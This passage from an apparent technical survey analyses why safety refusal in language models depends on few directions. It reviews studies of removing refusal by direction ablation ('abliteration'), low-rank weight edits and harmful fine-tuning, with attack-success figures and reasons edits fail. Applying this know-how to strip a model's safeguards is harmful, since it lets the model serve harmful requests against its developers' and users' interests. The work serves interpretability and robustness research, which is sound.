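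Similar inputs limit the gradient's rank, just as similar error signals do. *MSign* (2026) gives the general rule that the gradient's rank can't exceed that of its lower-rank factor.

Low-rank gradients are common in all kinds of training. *GaLore* (2024) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that a gradient's stable rank falls as training proceeds, because training corrects some parts of the error quickly and leaves a few that shrink slowly. *Optimal low-rank stochastic gradient estimation for LLM training* (2026) cites a finding that the gradient of a 1,024 by 1,024 value matrix typically has only about 10 dominant directions. A low-rank gradient therefore needs no explanation specific to refusal, but we still need to explain why refusals of such different requests share the same few directions.

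### Refusals that begin with the same word

At its last step, a model compares its final activation with a vector wₖ for each word k it could write next (strictly, each token), and converts the scores into probabilities pₖ. If the training answer begins with the word r, the error signal for that word is

g = (p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + p₃w₃ + …) − w_r

Gradient descent subtracts g, which moves the activation towards the vector for r and away from the average vector of the words the model had predicted.

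When every refusal begins with "I", the error signals are likely to share a direction, though this isn't guaranteed. Every signal contains the same term, −w_I, but the rest depends on the model's predictions, which can differ between prompts. Suppose the vectors are (1, 0) for "I", (0, 1) for "Sure" and (0, −1) for "Here". If the model gives "Sure" and "Here" a probability of one half each on every prompt, their vectors cancel and every error signal is (−1, 0). If it gives "Sure" a probability of one on the first prompt and "Here" a probability of one on the second, the signals are (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), which are perpendicular.

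Labunets proves an exact result for the training targets. Make a table with one row per refusal and one column per word, and put a 1 under each refusal's first word and 0 everywhere else. The columns are perpendicular, because each refusal has only one first word. The squared singular values are therefore the number of times each opening occurs, and

stable rank = number of refusals / count of the commonest opening

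The stable rank equals one divided by the fraction of refusals that begin with the most common opening word. If 60 of 80 refusals begin with the same word, the stable rank is 80/60, or 1.33. It stays at 1.33 whether the other 20 all share a second opening word or each use a different one, although the rank is 2 in the first case and 21 in the second. If the 80 refusals are spread evenly over 16 opening words, each word occurs five times and the stable rank is 16.

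The lemma describes words, so Labunets tested whether more varied words also produce more varied error signals. The test used the instruction-tuned version of OLMo-2-1B, an open-weight model with about 1 billion parameters and 16 layers. Labunets paired 80 harmful prompts with refusals drawn from pools of 1 to 16 openings, without changing the model. More openings raised the stable rank of the first-word error signals in all the middle and late layers. At the last layer the rise soon levelled off, because the model's own predictions stayed the same. Between layer 7 and the last layer, the stable rank rose by a factor of 1.9 to 2.5, depending on the pool.

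A theorem in the paper assumes that one linear map carries the error signals back for every prompt. Under that assumption, the stable rank can change between layers by at most a factor of κ², where κ is the map's largest singular value divided by its smallest. One map that Labunets fitted to the data had a κ of about 15, which would allow a factor of about 238, so the theorem explains little of the doubling measured in this model.

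### Tests in OLMo-2-1B

Labunets then looked for a link between these error signals and the refusal direction. For each prompt, the experiment took one tiny training step on the first word of an answer, recorded how the activation changed at the point where the answer begins, and restored the weights. It then compared these changes with the model's existing refusal activations, defined as each harmful prompt's activation minus the average for harmless prompts. The average of these differences is the vector r from which ablation gets its direction.

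With 60 prompts per data set, the activation changes and the refusal activations both had stable ranks of about 1 to 3. The largest direction's share of the squared size is one divided by the stable rank, so ablating one direction can remove at most 75% of the squared size at a stable rank of 1.33, and at most a third at a stable rank of 3.

The refusal direction partly matched the leading axis of these activation changes. The cosine between them at layer 7, averaged over seven data sets, is the 0.56 mentioned earlier. Random directions in this model would typically give about 0.02.

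On average, a training step on a refusal moved the activations towards the refusal direction. A step on random English words moved them away from it, as did a step on a compliant answer, which Labunets obtained by ablating the model.

The first words of an answer seem to account for the average refusal direction better than for the other directions in which refusal activations vary. At layer 15, training on refusals reproduced these other directions better than training on either of the other kinds of answer. At layer 7, where ablation works well, the overlap was lower and depended more on the prompts than on the answers.

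Labunets also examined the model's published checkpoints. The base model refused little, and ablation barely changed its behaviour. The model had a working refusal direction after supervised training on example answers, the kind of training the theory covers. But ablation removed considerably more refusal after the later stages, which used preference comparisons and reinforcement learning, and the theory doesn't explain that increase.

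If repeated openings make refusal easy to ablate, varied openings should make it harder. Labunets first sorted prompts that the model already refused into sets with 1 to 16 different openings. The sets with more openings had higher stable ranks, and ablation had slightly less effect on them. But the sets contained different prompts, so other differences between the prompts could explain the result.

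Controlled training avoids this problem. Labunets took 40 harmless chemistry prompts, trained the model to refuse them with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings, and compared the models when each first refused at least 60% of the prompts. More openings gave a higher stable rank and a smaller drop in refusal after ablation. In two runs that Labunets followed through training, the largest drop was 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 points with 16, a difference of seven prompts if both rates cover the same 40.

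In this experiment, the effect of ablation peaked early in training and then faded, so the result depends on the length of training as well as the wording. The model also had a refusal mechanism before the experiment, and training may have connected chemistry questions to that mechanism instead of building a new one.

The paper is a case study of one small model on English prompts. Labunets estimated each refusal direction from the same prompts used to test ablation, which biases the results in favour of ablation. Each training step used one example and only the first word of its answer. The main gap for the rank of weight updates is that Labunets measured activations and their gradients, but not the singular values of ΔW.

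### Gradients of the weights themselves

Zhang and colleagues decomposed weight gradients as part of a method for repairing fine-tuned models by training them on a single refusal. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 95.5% of test requests. Further training on one refusal lowered this to 0%. Keeping only the 20 largest directions of that refusal's gradient in each weight matrix also restored safety.

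In Llama-2 7B, three general refusals left harmful answers at 0% to 0.3%, while refusals specific to one category of harm left them at 0.6% to 16.4%. The general refusal that Zhang and colleagues give as an example begins with "Sorry", while their category-specific example begins with an explanation that the act may be illegal. This is consistent with the first words causing the difference, although the requests differed too.

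Zhang and colleagues also report that the output directions of one refusal's gradient overlap by 0.75 to 0.94 with those of a gradient averaged over all 256 refusals in their set. Unless they discarded the faint directions first, this overlap is not good evidence that different refusals push the weights the same way. The formula they give counts every direction equally, however faint, and 256 refusals contain enough tokens to span most of the output space, so without that step the overlap would be high for almost any text.

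### An earlier account from a toy model

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied how safety training changes a model's weights. They trained a transformer with about 3 million parameters on an artificial language. Each input combined a task with something to perform it on, and the combination could make the input unsafe, just as "design" is harmless with "cycle" but not with "bomb". Safety training taught the model to follow safe instructions and answer every unsafe one with the same "null" token.

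In feed-forward matrices near the end of the model, ΔW responded strongly to unsafe inputs and hardly at all to safe ones. It also wrote mostly to output directions that the original matrix didn't use. This second result is partly expected, because the matrix turns 192 numbers into 768 and so leaves at least three quarters of the output space unused. The better evidence is that ordinary instruction training wrote to the unused directions much less.

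Safety training also changed the shape of the activations, so that one direction held 62% of the variance among unsafe inputs, compared with 12% among safe ones. Dividing one by these shares gives stable ranks of about 1.6 and 8.3 for activations centred on each group's mean. When Jain and colleagues scaled ΔW beyond its trained size, the model resisted attacks better and still performed well on safe inputs.

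Every unsafe input in this experiment had the same target, which is the extreme case of the first-word lemma, with a stable rank of exactly one, so the toy model can't show whether varied refusals would have left the unsafe activations more spread out. Labunets varied the refusals but didn't measure the weights, so neither experiment covers every step from wording to ΔW to activations.

Jain and colleagues found similar clusters of safe and unsafe prompts in the chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. To study the weight changes, they had to compare Llama-2's chat model with its base model, because Meta hadn't released the version from just before safety training. That difference includes everything the model learned in becoming a chat model. Ponkshe and colleagues found that the main output directions of such differences aren't specific to safety. The toy result is compatible with this,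 because the update's stronger response to unsafe inputs comes from its rows, which determine what it responds to.

### Training several refusal directions on purpose

A model can learn refusals with repeated openings without relying on one direction. Coalson and Hong's ten rounds of training produced refusal that survived the deletion of all ten directions. They used refusals written by the original model, so the openings were probably about as repetitive as before, but training could no longer use the directions it had already found. A single direction seems to be the easiest solution for training to reach when refusals are alike, and blocking it makes training find others.

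The ten directions contribute unequally to refusal. In the final Llama-3-8B, Coalson and Hong added each one separately to the activations for harmless prompts. Five lowered compliance below 80%, including three that lowered it below 10%. The first five directions were active on harmful prompts, while the last five showed almost no activity. Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds may have produced nonlinear mechanisms that a search for directions can't capture.

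The finished model is also still somewhat vulnerable to ablation. Deleting a direction newly optimised for that model raised the rate of harmful answers to 17%, far below the 93% that the same method produced on the original Llama-3-8B.

Coalson and Hong repeated the training with rank-128 adapters on Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Attack success rates stayed within about 0.6 percentage points of those after full fine-tuning. So a weight update of limited rank can produce refusal that doesn't depend on a single direction in the activations.

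In another test, they started the model's answer with the first 5 to 25 tokens of a compliant one and let the model continue. The retrained Llama-3-8B went on to give harmful answers 83.5% to 87.5% of the time, even though it had several refusal directions. The rate was at most 5.5% in the retrained Gemma-2 2B, Gemma-2 9B and Qwen2.5-14B. At least in Llama, refusal still depended heavily on the answer's first few words.

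Coalson and Hong tested their models against adversarial prompts and ablation, but not against harmful fine-tuning. If a model has more refusal directions, fine-tuning might have to change more, or it might bypass all of them at once.

### Whether harmful fine-tuning should be low-rank too

Labunets did not study harmful fine-tuning, so extending the argument to it is an inference. There is a good reason to expect a low-rank start. Before harmful fine-tuning, a chat model might give nearly all the probability to "I" as the first word of its answer to any harmful request. If the training answer begins with some other word r, the error signal is approximately

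g ≈ w_I − w_r

The first term is the same for every example, even if the compliant answers all begin differently. The lemma's calculation also applies here, using a table with 1 under "I" and −1 under the training answer's first word. The table's stable rank is 1 if all the answers begin alike and 2N/(N + 1) if N answers have N different openings, which is 1.98 for 80 answers. Varied openings can spread out the targets of refusal training, but they can't raise the stable rank of these first errors to 2.

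Labunets's measurements fit this. Training steps on compliant answers and on random words both moved activations away from the refusal direction, and neither kind of answer begins like a refusal. Zhang and colleagues likewise describe the main directions of refusal gradients as nearly opposite to those of harmful gradients.

A finished update is much less certain to stay low-rank. The shared term shrinks as the model stops predicting "I", and the remaining errors come from the rest of each answer, which may run to hundreds of tokens on a subject unrelated to the other answers. Most training methods also rescale the step for each weight separately, so the total update is not a plain sum of gradients.

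The first steps of fine-tuning may not show which directions matter later. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a different theory for fine-tuning on harmless tasks. It proves, in a mathematical model, that safety depends on a few directions in which the loss curves sharply. Early steps can avoid these directions, but curvature then steers training into them. The resulting damage to alignment grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time multiplies it by 16. If harmful fine-tuning behaves at all similarly, an analysis of one step will miss part of the damage.

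Zhou and colleagues' repair assumes that the harmful part of an update is low-rank, but measurements of updates support this only weakly. Lee and colleagues found that harmful updates were barely more concentrated in a few directions than harmless ones, so most of the concentration could come from the general tendency of gradients towards low rank rather than from anything specific to refusal.

Even if the harmful update to each matrix were rank-one, the updates might not match ablation. Ablation removes the same direction r̂ from every matrix, but the harmful updates can each write to a different direction, because the layers in between transform the signal w_I − w_r as it passes from the end of the model back to each earlier matrix.

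## Models in which one direction may not be enough

Arditi and colleagues removed most refusals from 13 chat models by deleting one direction, which takes a rank-one update to each writing matrix. Other researchers have since found several refusal directions in a single model. If an edit had to delete all of them, rank one would not be enough. Deleting k directions at once changes a writing matrix by

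ΔW = −VVᵀW

where the columns of V are k perpendicular unit vectors. This update has rank k at most.

### Cones of refusal directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They adjusted a vector until adding it made the model refuse harmless requests and deleting it made the model answer harmful ones, while changing its other answers as little as possible. Deleting these directions removed refusal about as well as deleting the difference of means, and the resulting drop in TruthfulQA scores was about 40% smaller on average.

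They then looked for whole families of such directions. A refusal cone contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λᵢ below zero

of N perpendicular unit vectors, and each direction in the cone should control refusal by itself. Wollschläger and colleagues tested 256 random directions from each cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tried, although more of the sampled directions worked poorly as the dimension rose. The decline came sooner in smaller Qwen models, perhaps because their residual streams are narrower and have less room for separate refusal directions.

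Deleting any one direction in an ideal cone is enough to remove refusal, so a larger cone gives a wider choice of rank-one edits. A five-dimensional cone therefore does not imply that removing refusal takes a rank-five update.

### Dimension of a representation and rank of an edit

The rank an edit needs to remove refusal depends on how many dimensions the refusal signals occupy and on how later layers use them. Suppose two coordinates of the residual stream carry these signals, and the model refuses only when both exceed 1. The model refuses a harmful request that produces the activation (3, 3). Setting either coordinate to zero gives (0, 3) or (3, 0), and the model complies. A rank-one edit is therefore enough to remove refusal here, even though the signals occupy two dimensions.

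Now suppose the model refuses when either coordinate exceeds 1, and that some harmful requests produce (3, 0) and others (0, 3). Deleting a unit direction (a, b) leaves 3b² in the first coordinate for the first group and 3a² in the second coordinate for the second group. Because a² + b² = 1, these add up to 3, so at least one of them is 1.5 or more. The model therefore still refuses at least one group, whichever direction the edit deletes. To remove refusal for both groups, ablation has to delete both coordinates, which takes rank two.

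Perpendicular directions can also be stages of the same process. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-of-means direction, but deleting either one weakened the other in later layers. An edit that deletes one can therefore partly disable the other.

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, found that refusal vectors pointing in quite different directions acted on later layers through nearly the same connections between model components. They obtained vectors for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B in three ways, and the cosines between them were only 0.10 to 0.42. For each vector, roughly a tenth of the connections carried most of the effect. These sets of connections overlapped by about 90% or more, as a share of the smaller set. The connections found for one vector also reproduced most of the effect of another,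 while random sets twice as large reproduced less than 10%. However, the experiment added and subtracted vectors at one layer and did not test ablation.

Some evidence suggests that deleting one direction leaves some refusal behaviour intact. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for directions that don't affect one another, so that deleting one leaves the strength of the others unchanged at every layer. Each new direction was less effective than the last, but more effective than a random one. In Gemma 2 2B, deleting more of these directions removed more refusal, and deleting four or more worked better than deleting the difference-of-means direction. Deleting several difference-of-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar gain.

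This suggests that refusal in Gemma 2 2B has several partly separate mechanisms. But the experiment compared four or more optimised directions with a single difference-of-means direction, which may not be the best rank-one edit. The researchers also trained all the optimised directions on the same target answers, which they had produced with the difference-of-means direction.

Another way to judge the single-direction picture is to compare the refusal direction with the main change that alignment training makes to activations. In *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, Nakamura (2026) measured how much further this training shifts activations on harmful prompts than on ordinary ones. The average cosine between the leading direction of that difference and the refusal direction was 0.86 in Gemma 2 9B, 0.77 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.50 in Qwen2.5-7B. A weak match does not show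 that one direction is too few, however, because Kabir and Tiganj brought harmfulness in Qwen2.5-7B close to its maximum by ablating a single direction.

### Different kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) estimated separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, unqualified professional advice, incomplete questions and tasks the model can't perform. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

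Adding any of these directions had much the same effect. As the researchers increased the strength, refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together. At the highest strength they report for Gemma, the model refused 92–100% of harmful requests and 93–100% of harmless ones. Directions are bound to look alike when the model refuses nearly everything, so the similar rise at lower strengths is better evidence that their effects are similar. The directions differed mainly in the wording of the refusals. Some produced legal or moral objections, and others produced short replies saying that the model didn't understand.

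Joad and colleagues explain this with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to split an activation into a small number of recognisable features. The 11 directions shared a core of features, and each also had features specific to its subject or style. Two directions can therefore have a modest cosine similarity and still share the part that controls whether the model refuses.

Deleting the directions gave less uniform results:

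| Direction deleted | Qwen 7B | Llama-3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one category (range over 11) | 0.9–73.5% | 14.1–39.1% | 0–14.1% |
| From a mixture of all 11 categories | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

(Share of previously refused requests that the model no longer refused.)

The mixed direction is still a single direction, so deleting it takes a rank-one edit. Most of the failures in the first row therefore came from using a poor direction and do not show that rank one is too low. The remaining 13–31% of refusals could depend on other directions, or a better single direction might remove them.

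The low figures for individual categories call for some caution. On another test set, Joad and colleagues found that deleting the general safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals and left about 30–50% of refusals in categories unrelated to safety. In the test shown in the table, deleting the same direction removed only 2–14% of refusals, and a different mixture of prompts may not explain so large a gap.

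*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) defines the *steering dimensionality* of a behaviour as the smallest number of directions that reliably controls it. Control must improve as more directions are used, up to that number, and then level off. Adding the directions must also cause the behaviour, and deleting them must suppress it. An incoherent answer counts as a failure.

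In Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, one direction was enough to control refusals of harmful requests, and using two, three or five brought little improvement. Several methods of extracting the directions worked, which fits the finding that a model can have many usable refusal directions.

Refusals in general contexts were much harder to control. To study them, Wang and colleagues told the models to refuse every request, including harmless ones. Even five directions did not give reliable control. Deleting those directions had little effect in Llama, while in Qwen it changed refusal but made many answers incoherent. The direction for safety refusals didn't suppress these refusals either.

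The two estimates are not equivalent, however, because the safety directions came from activations on requests, before the model had answered, while the general directions came from activations at the end of completed answers. The general directions may therefore describe the features of a written refusal rather than what causes the model to refuse. In addition, a model that obeys an instruction to refuse everything is following instructions, and an edit aimed at safety refusals does not need to remove that ability. The result limits any claim about refusal in general, but it does not weaken the evidence that one direction is enough for harmful requests in these two models.

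*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) similarly reports that substantially more directions were needed to account for 80% of the variance in activations for mistaken refusals of harmless requests than for refusals of harmful ones. However, directions that account for variance do not necessarily control refusal, and much of the variance may come from the topics of the requests.

### Older and newer releases

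Wollschläger, Joad, Wang and their colleagues tested models of at most 14 billion parameters. The developer of one method for removing refusal has reported that deleting directions increasingly fails on newer models. Young (2026) tested this claim in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* on five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer release from the same family. In four of the pairs, each model had 22 to 32 billion parameters. Young used a classifier called WildGuard to measure refusal on 972 held-out harmful prompts.

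The direction-based edits had ranks of one to six, but an edit's rank can exceed the number of refusal directions it deleted. One edit deleted a single direction and then restored each row of the matrix to its original length. Rescaling rows by different factors generally makes an update full-rank, so Young stored a rank-three approximation. The rank-six edit deleted four directions in a similar way.

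Young compared these with a rank-50 edit that doesn't use a refusal direction. An optimiser adjusts each edited matrix so that its outputs on harmful prompts become more like its outputs on harmless prompts, which stay nearly the same.

| Pair | Unedited models | After direction-based edits | After the rank-50 edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B and Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
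| OLMo-2-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small 2409 and 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

(Refusal rate of the newer model minus that of the older one, in percentage points. The direction-based figures are averages over three or four edits.)

The newer models were not consistently harder to edit. In both Qwen pairs, the newer model refused more than the older one after direction-based edits, but the gap was about as large before any edit. In the OLMo pair, the clearest exception, the two models refused at nearly the same rate before editing, but the newer one refused far more after direction-based edits.

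The small increase in refusal in the Gemma pair depends on the prompts. Refusal rose by 49.3 points on a set of malicious-code requests that Young had compiled, but fell by 6.8 points on the four public sets. The OLMo increase appeared in both Young's set and the public sets.

The newer models' refusal rates show how the individual edits compare:

| Newer model | Unedited | One direction, plain | One direction, row lengths restored | Four directions | Rank 50 |
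|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9% | 74.3% | 14.0% | 38.0% | 40.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89.3% | 90.1% | 40.4% | 67.8% | 0.6% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.1% | 68.3% | 65.0% | 41.7% | 10.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.6% | 28.5% | 4.0% | 7.2% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.5% | 54.6% | 18.0% | 21.9% | 18.9% |

The number of directions was probably not the main obstacle. Deleting four directions worked better than both one-direction edits only in Olmo-3.1-32B. In Qwen3.8-27B, one of the one-direction edits left much less refusal than the rank-50 edit did.

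Olmo-3.1-32B is the best candidate for a model in which one direction is not enough, because refusal fell as the edits deleted more directions or used a higher rank. Young notes that varied refusal openings could explain this, since Labunets found that such variety raised the stable rank of refusal-related activation changes in a small OLMo model. But Young did not measure the dimension of refusal in any of these models.

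### Why the comparison does not isolate rank

The rank-50 edit differs from the direction-based edits in its objective and search space as well as its rank. Direction-based edits delete a direction estimated beforehand, while the rank-50 edit optimises each matrix for a particular effect on its outputs. Young ran this optimiser only at rank 50, so a rank-one update found the same way might have worked nearly as well in Gemma-4-31B, or much worse. Separating the effect of rank from the effect of the objective would require running the optimiser at several ranks.

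Young limited how far each edited model could drift from the original on harmless prompts. In the four larger pairs, this limit ruled out candidates with fewer refusals in all eight rank-50 searches, but in 15 of the 24 direction-based searches. A looser or tighter limit could therefore change the result of the comparison.

The rank-50 result also comes from one run per model. Young repeated the searches only for the smallest pair, using a different random seed. Refusal differed between the two seeds in all ten edited models, by a median of 9.4 points and as much as 25.2. After the rank-50 edit, the newer small model kept 14.2 points more refusal than the older one with the first seed, but this difference disappeared with the second. If runs on the larger models vary as much, some of the differences in the tables could come from chance. The direction-based increase in the OLMo pair was the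 only one distinguishable from this variation under both statistical models Young tried.

An edit can leave fewer refusals than Young's best edits did. A version of Qwen3.8-27B that someone else had edited and published refused 1.4% of the prompts, compared with 14.0% for Young's best edit. For Olmo-3.1-32B, the rates were 0.7% and 10.8%. Young also switched off the models' written reasoning. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) found that refusal in reasoning models depends on both the residual stream and the reasoning text, so counting directions in activations may miss part of what refusal depends on.

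### Other reasons for an edit to fail

The Gemma and OLMo models in Young's study normalise the output of each attention and feed-forward part before adding it to the residual stream. The model divides the output u by its overall size and multiplies each entry by a learned number, called a gain. If γ is the list of gains and ⊙ means multiplying matching entries, the vector that reaches the stream is

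y = (γ ⊙ u) / size(u)

Ablation makes u perpendicular to r̂, but unequal gains can give it a component along r̂. In the earlier two-by-two example, r̂ is (0.6, 0.8), and the edited matrix turns the input (1, 0) into (−0.8, 0.6), which is perpendicular to r̂. Gains of 1 and 2 change this output to (−0.8, 1.2), whose component along r̂ is 0.6×(−0.8) + 0.8×1.2 = 0.48 before the division by size. Editing the weights is therefore no longer equivalent to deleting the direction at run time, which acts on the stream itself.

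When Young corrected one of the direction-based edits for this leak, refusal fell by 19.9 points in Gemma-4-31B and by 3.1 to 7.5 points in the other three affected models. So part of the apparent resistance in Gemma-4-31B came from an incomplete edit, although the correction also lowered that model's average score on five ability tests by 21.4 points. The leak explains little of the difference between the two OLMo models. The newer model kept 61.4 points more refusal than the older one before the correction and 57.0 points more after it.

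Later layers may also compensate for what an edit deletes. Other researchers have observed this self-repair when they disabled parts of language models, and Joad and colleagues cite work by Prakash and colleagues (2026) on refusal features that stay dormant until earlier ones are suppressed. Refusal in such a model could look one-dimensional before the edit and still persist after the edit removes its main direction. This is the reverse of a refusal cone, where the representation has more dimensions than an edit needs to delete. Young did not measure self-repair. Some of the resistance might also come from partial editing, since the direction-based edits left the embedding matrix unchanged and could vary in strength between layers.

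The third possibility is a poor estimate of the direction. A few coordinates with very large values can dominate a difference of means. Suppose the estimate is (50, 3, 4), but only the last two coordinates affect refusal. The estimate has a cosine of about 0.1 with the useful direction (0, 0.6, 0.8), so deleting it removes only about 1% of a signal along that direction. Other researchers have blamed failed ablations of Gemma 3 models on such outliers. Young considered this explanation for Gemma-4-31B, where the plain one-direction edit did not reduce refusal, but did not test it. Gemma-2-27B also has outliers in its gains, and the same edit had some effect there. The other one-direction edit cut refusal in Gemma-4-31B by more than half, so the plain edit's failure doesn't show that one direction is useless in that model.

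In an informal forum report on small models, the author deleted the best single direction found in Llama-3.2-1B and obtained a compliance score of only 21%. Deleting four directions from neighbouring layers raised the score to 36%, and the author concluded that refusal in this model occupies several dimensions.

This is weak evidence, because the same report gave a compliance score of only about 15% for Llama-3.2-3B, a model in which Glass and colleagues cut refusal from 97% to 8% by deleting one direction. A failed search for one direction therefore does not show that no such direction exists. The search may have failed because the forum author matched harmful and harmless prompts by topic. Young cites a study by Petrov (2026) in which topic-matched prompts failed to produce a working refusal direction. But matching made little difference when the forum author tested it on Qwen 1.8B, so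 it may not be the cause.
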